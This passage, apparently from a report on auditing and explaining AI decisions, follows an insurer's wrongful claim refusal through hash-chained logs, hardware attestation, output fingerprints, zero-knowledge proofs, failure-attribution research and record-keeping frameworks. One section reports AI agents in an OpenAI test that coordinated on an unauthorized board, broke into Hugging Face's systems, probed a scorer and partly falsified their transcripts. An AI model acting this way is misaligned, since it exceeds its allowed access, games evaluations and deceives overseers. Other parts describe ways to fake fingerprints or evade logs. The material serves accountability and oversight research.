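The insurer can add a *digital signature* to the root, using a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the insurer can't later deny having approved that root. But the insurer could also sign a rewritten log. With a *trusted timestamp*, an outside authority signs the root together with the time. If the insurer rewrites the log after a complaint, it cannot get a timestamp for the new root from before the complaint.

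A dishonest insurer could keep two versions of the log, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks, and their checker found none of them using the chain and tree alone, because each version was internally consistent. It found all ten once it could compare the versions with roots published in one place. That place could be a regulator's files, a public log that accepts only additions, or a blockchain.

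They chose a blockchain because the two sides of a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate that 100,000 entries, with one root per 100, would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They didn't test signed or timestamped logs for comparison, and they accept that a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. An insurer, for example, could send each day's root to its regulator.

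Publishing a root protects only the entries it covers. The insurer can still rewrite later entries until it publishes the next root, and it could delay publication on purpose, so someone has to check that it publishes the roots on time.

Keeping such a log takes little computing time. In tests on synthetic data, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.

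### What current tools offer

Wang and colleagues grade the assurance of a trace as logged, tamper-evident or attested. If a trace is *tamper-evident*, someone can detect later changes to it. They found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Those systems may have features that the descriptions omit, and the comparison didn't cover every system, but a firm that buys such a tool shouldn't assume that its traces have any of these protections.

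Some newer systems, including Agent Flight Recorder, offer a way to show that the record has not been altered. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe another, a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry. They work for the company behind it, and say that it keeps traces in a hashed ledger and adds SHA-256 hashes to the evidence it prepares for audits. Bindschaedler and colleagues also mention a draft internet standard for hash-chained agent logs with optional signatures, but note that it has no outside anchoring and no evaluation.

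Before relying on any of these, the insurer should find out who else receives the hashes. If the hashes are stored only beside the records, whoever edits a record can replace its hash too.

### Deleting personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If the insurer deletes the customer's message from record 3, nobody can recalculate h₃, so a lawful deletion looks like tampering.

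The usual remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain. Agent Flight Recorder splits each entry into a payload, which holds the content, and a short record with the payload's hash and a few details such as the time and the tool's name. Only the short record enters the chain, so the insurer can encrypt the payload, store it elsewhere and later delete it without breaking the chain. After that, an auditor can still confirm that the entry existed but can't read it. Destroying the encryption key also makes any forgotten backups unreadable.

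In this system, the software uses a master secret to generate a key for each batch of entries, then uses the batch key to generate a key for each entry. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can therefore receive only those three keys. But deleting one entry's key doesn't make the entry permanently unreadable while the batch key exists, because the software can generate the entry's key again. Destroying the batch key makes the other entries in the batch unreadable too, unless the insurer re-encrypts them with new keys first. Giving each customer a separate random key would make deletion easier.

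The hash that remains can also reveal the deleted payload. If a payload contains only "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each payload before hashing it, as long as the insurer deletes that number along with the payload.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the regulation depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. The insurer should also make sure that no dispute is open before it destroys a key.

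### Missing and false entries

An intact chain cannot reveal events that were never recorded. If the insurer's software bypassed the recorder for some refusals, the chain would still pass every check. It also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written. If record 1 had listed only A and C as the search results from the start, its hash would still be valid. An attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log can add false entries in the same way. Entries covered by an earlier published root are safe, but the new ones cannot be trusted.

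One precaution is to keep the log where the program it records cannot access it. A proxy on a separate machine can save each model call and immediately send a copy to storage that accepts only additions. This matters most for agents that can run commands, because an agent with access to its own log could change it.

Another way to detect changes is to compare the log with records that somebody else holds. If the model's provider bills the insurer for 10,412 calls and the log contains 10,409, three are missing. The customer's copy of her policy shows the real start date, so it would expose the employee's edit without any cryptography.

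The insurer can also number requests as they arrive and print the number on each letter. A gap in the numbers then points to a missing record, and a customer whose number isn't in the log can prove the omission. The insurer must assign the number before the request reaches any point where it could bypass the recorder. Agent Flight Recorder also numbers its entries, but it counts only the events that reach it.

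An engineer can test whether record 1 was accurate by running the customer's question against the saved copy of the index and checking whether the search returns B. The insurer should also publish a hash of that copy, or someone could alter the index to match a false record.

### Secure hardware

None of this shows which model wrote the letter, and a version name in the log is only the provider's claim. A *trusted execution environment* can supply stronger evidence. It is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the owner's operating system. The hardware hashes the program loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the chip protects. This signed statement is called *remote attestation*. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a published program. If the program also hashes the model's weights as it loads them,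 the signed statement can include that hash to identify the model.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one machine with and without this protection. The protection reduced a language model's output per second by about 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

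The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the isolation. A stolen signing key would let an attacker sign false statements, and some designs have known gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics chip, but leaves the graphics chip's own memory and the direct links between H100s unprotected. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

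### Fingerprints of the calculation

Someone who has the model's weights can check an answer by running the model again. With the batch-independent programs described earlier, and the same hardware and software, the results should match exactly. Otherwise, the checker has to determine whether any differences come from harmless rounding or from a different model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks an answer using the numbers in the model's last hidden layer. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values and their positions, compressed to 258 bytes. The checker feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, extracts the same values and accepts the answer if they differ from the saved ones by less than set limits. The limits work because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.

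For a model with 13 billion parameters, creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds. For a 600-token letter, the fingerprint would take up about 5 kilobytes and add about a sixth of a second to the provider's work. In tests, the method caught every change of model, every change between 16-bit and 32-bit answers that it was meant to catch, and every altered prompt, including one with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues expect smaller prompt changes or light retraining to be much harder to detect.

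Matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write a letter by other means, then run the promised model over the finished text and submit the resulting fingerprints. This would not save the provider much computation, so fingerprints still discourage the use of a cheaper model, but they are weaker evidence in a dispute about where a particular sentence came from.

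Token-DiFR also checks the choice of words. The provider and the checker use the same seed, so they should draw the same token almost every time. In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. For each mismatch, the checker calculates how far the provider's token fell behind the expected one, then averages this over many tokens. The method needs no extra data from the provider beyond the seed and sampling procedure. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, but subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A one-page letter is therefore long enough to reveal a crude substitution, but detecting smaller changes would take many letters.

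Both approaches require the weights, so the insurer can't use them on a closed rented model. The provider could check its own service, or an auditor with access to the weights could check it. Customers of open models can also test a provider with requests at temperature zero, which need no shared seed, but a dishonest provider could use the full model only for those requests.

### Mathematical proofs

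A *zero-knowledge proof* can show, without revealing a model's weights, that this particular model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights as a hash fixes a text. The provider then expresses the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all.

The checker can verify the calculation without repeating it. Much of a language model's work consists of long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* lets the checker test a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number and the provider has to give a consistent reply. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a provider that claimed a false total would almost certainly fail one of them.

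Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need weeks for a 2,000-token reply. They multiplied the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, which overstates the time needed to check a finished reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds for a pass covering 2,048 tokens, and describes newer systems that prove a whole reply at once.

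Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, generated a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The proof covers every generated token, the random draws and where the model stopped. It was 135 megabytes and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Across his tests, generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. The provider has to answer customers with that version, whose most likely next token matched the usual version's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the current system for open models.

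He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. By default, it proves only one token per request, and it offers a looser, optional check for whole replies. It does not check the random draws, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes.

A proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer or give anyone the weights. The customer still relies on the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and somebody to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the provider advertised. The letter refusing the claim was wrong, but a valid proof would show only that this model wrote it when given this context.

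If the insurer's provider offers none of these methods, the insurer can still ask it to include a signed statement of the model version with each answer. The statement could be false, but the provider could not later deny having made it.

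## Finding the cause of a failure from the record

An engineer with a complete and unaltered trace still has to work out which step caused the failure. The trace of the refused claim has only six spans, so she can examine each one. An agent that plans its own work may produce hundreds, and researchers have been testing whether language models can find the faulty step, a task they call *failure attribution*.

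The usual definition of the cause is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let τ(t) be the run that would have followed from a correct step t. The decisive step of a failed run is then

t* = min { t : Y(τ(t)) = 1 }.

In the refused claim, the refusal rate would have fallen from 90 to 5 per cent if the search had returned only A and C. Since the model's outputs vary, success here means a low enough refusal rate. Correcting the model's draft would also have prevented the wrong letter, but the search counts as the cause under the definition because it came first. The insurer's failure to withdraw the old wording came earlier still, but it can't count as the cause because it has no span.

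### What a finished log leaves out

The definition refers to a run that never happened, so a log alone cannot show whether a step meets it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads finished logs cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

MAST lists 14 types of failure in systems with several agents, grouped under system design, coordination between agents, and checking of results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that its creators derived the types from 150 traces, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST as covering more than 1,600. Faulty checks also occur in many successful runs, so an engineer who finds one in a failed run has not necessarily found the cause. The list can still suggest what to change. MAST's creators changed the design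 of whole systems and saw gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent, but these gains did not confirm that the label on any single run was correct.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the same problem when they examined a collection of 24,000 runs to find out which channel delivered the hostile instructions that led agents into unsafe actions. Replies from outside services had carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 per cent of all the tasks they could label used that channel. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for that channel, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so they could not tell from the data whether the channel mattered.

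### Asking a model to name the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains failed runs of systems with several agents. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *Agent-level accuracy* is how often a method names the right agent, and *step-level accuracy* is how often it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent-level accuracy is the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a run. On average across the original tests, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

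The simplest method gives a model the whole log at once. Another goes through the log in order and asks the model at each step whether the decisive error has occurred. In the original tests, the whole-log method was better at identifying the agent responsible for the failure. The step-by-step method was better at finding the step where the error occurred, with an accuracy of 25.5 per cent on logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 12.5 per cent for the whole-log method. However, it needs many more model calls, and the model has to judge each step without seeing the consequences.

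Failures were harder to locate in hand-crafted systems. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that when a small model read these systems' logs all at once, many of its guesses were more than 30 steps from the marked step. Some researchers also count near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports accuracy with a tolerance, which accepts any guess within a fixed distance of the right step. A near miss may be enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps, but not for software that has to repair the run.

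Marking decisive steps by hand is slow, so other teams generate failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* replays runs and injects faults to produce labelled examples. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these examples beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Aegis also generates such examples automatically. Both regenerate the whole run, so the part before the fault may change too. To avoid this, *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and only then injects a failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The location of each injected error is certain, but these errors may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

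Scores on the original benchmark have improved a great deal. The table uses figures from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which also gives the score you would get by always naming the same position in the log.

| Who&When logs | Best step accuracy in the original tests | Best published by 2026 | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
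| Automatically generated systems | 25.5% | 52% | 16% (always the first step) |
| Hand-crafted systems | 8.8% | 28% | 12% (always the last step) |

Even the best methods therefore miss the marked step in about half of the easier cases and nearly three-quarters of the harder ones. An engineer could still use them to decide where to start reading the record.

### When the last step is usually the answer

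Always guessing the same position works much better on some other collections. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. Naming the last step as the cause was right for 67 to 96 per cent of failures on three of their five sets. Their own method, which looks for unusual activity inside the network, was right for only 12 per cent on the set where the fixed rule scored 96.

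The rule works because of how the researchers assigned the labels. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, often by handing the customer to a human, and no earlier step had made failure unavoidable. By convention, the researchers then labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' changes to the database one at a time and checked after each whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1 per cent, contained a change that made that impossible. In those 66, this decisive step tended to fall in the middle of the run, and always naming the last step was little better than chance. The share of failures with a decisive step also varied by task. For one agent, it was 2.3 per cent on shop tasks and 36.4 per cent on airline tasks.

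Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's *positional lift*, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always naming the same step, using whichever position scores best. If always naming the first step scores best, at 16 per cent, a method that scores 52 per cent has a lift of 36 points. Several published systems keep a clear lift on Who&When. In the 30 comparisons Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves, only six showed a reliable lift, and all six involved finding the first error in a mathematical solution.

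### Disagreement about the cause

A failure often has more than one correct answer, but accuracy scores are calculated as if it had only one. In TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, models must find and classify every error in a trace. The best model at its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 TRAIL traces and found that annotators had marked more than one error in 81.1 per cent of them, with an average of four. If only one of those errors counts as the cause, a method that names another will be marked wrong, even if correcting either would have made the run succeed.

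Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what counts as the cause of a failure. In the airline tests, a language model acting as a judge agreed with the labels on 41 per cent of failures in one set and 5 per cent in another. It tended to name an early mistake, whereas the label marked the point of giving up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the labelling convention to the judge, agreement rose to 85 and 31 per cent.

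Analysts could disagree about the refused claim in the same way. One could blame the search for returning B, another the model for following it, and a third the phrase check for not testing dates. Correcting any one of these steps could have stopped the letter. The insurer gains little by making the analysts agree on a single cause. A report that lists all three steps, with the evidence for each, also shows where the insurer could add a second safeguard.

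### Correcting a step and running the rest again

Another approach is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes several small corrections to a step, and software reruns everything after it. The system labels the step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction makes the run succeed. This rule can identify the wrong step, because each extra correction raises the chance that the run succeeds by accident.

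*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step the agent took and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its author has so far validated it only on synthetic cases with a known cause.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to score the diagnosis itself. A model reads a failed run, names a step and proposes one replacement action. Software restores the simulated environment to its state before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a *placebo*. The score is the difference in success rates:

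causal repair = (successes with the new action)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and one of five with the placebo, the diagnosis scores 60 points. Without the placebo comparison, it would have scored 80, which includes credit for a success the agent could have achieved without the correction.

The tasks simulate the back office of an online shop. In some, an agent must work out what a customer is owed and find the current policy among outdated ones, much like the insurer's assistant. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again. Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. When the researchers forced a strong model to make its correction at the last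 step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so this test doesn't reward simply choosing the last step.

The score shows that a correction worked, but not that it addressed the earliest cause, because a late action can sometimes undo an early mistake. The method also needs far more computation than reading a log, because each diagnosis requires ten continuations of runs that averaged 66 steps. It would be unsuitable for an agent whose actions affect real customers, unless the engineer had a safe copy of every system the agent used.

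A restored copy may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The final outcome was the same in every case, so checking only whether a run succeeded would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 copies matched the original run. They therefore want anyone who uses replay to measure and publish how often an unaltered replay matches the original.

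Deleting an action from an agent's log without undoing its effects doesn't show everything the action caused. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds a customer, and an engineer deletes the refund from the log but leaves it in the database. When the agent continues, its log no longer matches the database. Its behaviour shows the effect of having read about the refund, but not the full effect of having made it. To measure the full effect, the engineer has to restore the database as well and restart the agent from before the refund.

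### Noticing a failure while it happens

A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it. In a second test by Canale and Soulis, five models each watched runs unfold, without being told which would fail, and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining finished failures but was the weakest supervisor. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at supervising than at explaining failures.

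Many failures also give no warning. An agent can stop early and still write a polite, fluent reply. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether their agents had succeeded, but it labelled 99 per cent of the runs failures, so its verdicts were almost useless. A detector that compared the network's internal activity with that of successful runs did better. Given a failed run and a successful one, it would rank the failed run as more suspicious 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for a rule based on transcript length.

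This detector needs white-box access, so the insurer could not use it on a rented model. Even with that access, it would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10 per cent of good runs, only a quarter of its alerts would be real if 5 per cent of runs failed, and only 6 per cent would be real if 1 per cent failed.

### The Tempe crash

Investigators of a serious accident can rarely rerun it, so they rely heavily on the record. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and obtained the car's recorded perception outputs.

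The records of the Uber crash showed that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and had first classified her as a vehicle. The label then changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict her path. It often predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

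This is a system explanation. The board could explain the late reaction to a woman with a bicycle from the sequence of labels, the rule that discarded her positions, and the delay in braking, without knowing which numbers inside the network made her look like a vehicle. It also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, which a list of labels alone would not have shown.

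It is harder to say which step was decisive, because the pedestrian might have survived if the software had kept her earlier positions, if the car had braked without the delay, or if the safety driver had been attentive. The board gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. This was partly a judgement about responsibility. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the board that the car would have started to brake about four seconds before the impact. This result supports the diagnosis of the software, although Uber ran the test itself and had changed more than one thing.

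### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises for the investigation they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

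Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

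The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' stated reasoning. How OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the investigators could conclude. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. Before the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators could use this broader set to estimate that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had taken part in it.

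They also checked how much was missing by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had written each one. From the matches, they concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but gaps in the transcripts meant they could read only a little over 90 per cent of it. Some agents had also communicated outside the board.

The investigators reconstructed parts of the account. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those. They also sorted the messages with a classifier that often confused two categories, so they merged the two. Their hourly charts of what the agents discussed therefore rest on inferred links, even though the messages themselves are instrumented records. The account of the agents' motives rests largely on declared records, because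 the main evidence is what the agents wrote as their reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had partly falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. A hash chain would not resolve this, because it protects an entry only after the software has written it.

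### Using AI to read the record

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used for the analysis were unreliable. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand but had to accept much of the analysis unchecked. They say nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

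They also could not test their explanations by running the main model again. OpenAI told them that even its own researchers could no longer use it. To work out why the agents misbehaved, they had to rely mainly on the records.

The test in OpenAI's report had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits the investigators' view that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but doesn't prove it, because hard tasks also gave agents more time to find the board. OpenAI later ran the test with the software and instructions it uses in its products, and reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Because this intervention changed the software and the instructions together, it doesn't separate their effects, and OpenAI calls some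 of these experiments preliminary.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's records contained warnings weeks before the attack. Its report gives this sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board in June |
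| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. It admits that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

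Staff had already connected the June alert with the right test, so more detailed logging would not have solved this problem. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring someone to stop the test. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring of stated reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The independent investigation did not assess that claim because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

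### Grading the findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's division of access into white-, grey- and black-box helps in deciding how much confidence each finding deserves. Wijk and colleagues had grey-box access. The table shows grades for findings from both reports.

| Finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Saved messages, matched with transcripts | Anyone with the two datasets |
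| They wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Messages and stated reasoning | Anyone with the datasets, though the reasoning may be incomplete |
| Impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour | More discussion of unsolved tasks | Someone able to run the model on solvable versions |
| OpenAI's product software and instructions reduce such behaviour | OpenAI's later tests | Someone able to run the same tests |
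| Training had reinforced unauthorized communication | OpenAI's review of training records | OpenAI, or an auditor with white-box access |

The grade of the evidence depends on the question as well as the level of access. Grey-box records are strong evidence that the agents exchanged messages, but much weaker evidence of why they developed the habit.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It supplied the data, and the investigators could not search its infrastructure themselves. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI had responded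 well.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to print at most 30 extracts of the agents' original reasoning, whereas their private report contained over 100. They had to paraphrase others, and marked where they did so. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this without the missing material.

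The investigators accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, but METR's need for future access was a less visible source of pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

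METR regards the investigation as a strong precedent, and OpenAI's cooperation supports that view. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of transcripts, which led them to revise their report substantially. But the investigators depended on OpenAI's willingness to give them this access. In contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board had legal powers to demand evidence about the Tempe crash and could decide for itself which questions to ask.

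## Explaining a decision to the person affected and to a regulator

A customer whose insurer refuses her claim needs to know why and how to get a person to review it. She has none of the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, and most of what such a board collects would not help her. A regulator needs to reconstruct the process, test it, and find out how many other customers received similar refusals. The insurer can use the same record to answer both, but it has to write a separate explanation for each.

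The customer's might read:

> We refused your claim by mistake. Our automated assistant cited last year's policy wording, which excludes burst pipes. Your policy started after the current wording came into force, and that wording covers burst pipes. None of our staff checked the letter before we sent it. We have withdrawn the refusal, and a claims handler will now assess your claim. If you disagree with the result, you can send us more information and ask a different person to review it.

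The regulator's might read:

> The search returned both the current wording and the wording it replaced, because nobody had removed the old wording from the index. The saved context shows that the model received both, along with the policy's start date. We reran the saved call 20 times, and the model refused the claim 18 times. Without the old wording, it refused once in 20 runs. The old wording therefore influenced the refusal, but we do not know why the model followed it. The phrase check did not test dates. We have removed the old wording and are reviewing every letter whose model call received it. We attach the trace, a copy of the index and the test results.

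The first letter says the assistant "cited" the old wording, which anyone can see from the refusal. It doesn't promise payment, because the claim may have to meet other conditions. The second letter says "influenced" because the insurer ran the experiment, and it states what the experiment could not show.

### Making the whole process reviewable

The insurer can write the second letter only if it kept the right records. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a method for deciding which records to keep. They borrow it from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. A decision-maker has no general duty to give reasons, but must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant.

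A reviewer can apply that test to an automated decision without understanding the model, by looking at what went into the decision. The refusal of the claim would fail, because last year's wording was irrelevant to a policy that started later. Cobbe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to review a private company's process in the same way, whatever standards apply to it, but they don't want to hold private companies to public-sector standards.

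They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The table adds examples of what the insurer might keep.

| Stage | Steps | Records for the insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the insurer wanted the assistant, who approved it, and the contract with the model's provider |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The provider's documentation, and the insurer's own tests before launch |
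| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The trace, the index on that day, staff procedures, and what happened after the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the case, what they found, what they changed, and what they told whom |

If the project plan gave nobody the job of withdrawing old documents, the mistake began in the first stage, before the assistant handled its first claim, and the trace could not explain it. The contract matters for a similar reason. Cobbe and colleagues recommend terms that let a buyer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. They cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company.

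At the decision-making stage, the records have to show what happened, since practice often departs from the written procedure. A rule in the insurer's manual that staff review every refusal doesn't prove that anyone reviewed this one.

Keeping too many records can hide the important ones and puts personal data at risk. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want information to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will receive it. They also object to explanations that leave the public to figure out how a model works, since people often have no choice about whether a model makes decisions about them.

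Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it. They acknowledge that even a reviewable process may reveal little about a company's business model or power over people, and that records are of little use unless someone can act on them.

### Ten questions for one decision

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to later work. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes one for individual decisions. He calls a true record *sufficient* if someone with no other information, apart from the material cited in it, could use it to explain the decision, recognize its limits, repeat the reasoning (or learn why nobody can), and challenge the result. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. If a record leaves any of the questions unanswered, it fails to support at least one of the uses.

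The table puts the questions to the files that the insurer had on the day it sent the refusal.

| Question | Answer in the insurer's files |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The customer asked whether her policy covered a burst pipe |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Not stated, though the two wordings disagree |
| What material did the decision use? | Passages A, B and C, and the start date |
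| Who or what decided? | The assistant, without a human |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The letter cites B but gives no rule for choosing between wordings |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | A refusal of this claim |
| What does the result not establish? | Not stated |
| What has to stay true for the result to hold? | Not stated; B had to be in force on the start date |
| Can someone work the decision out again? | Partly, because the model's answers vary |
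| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The letter explains how to complain but gives no grounds |

The most useful gaps are in the fifth and eighth rows. To record that B was in force on the customer's start date, the software would have had to compare the dates, and the comparison would have failed.

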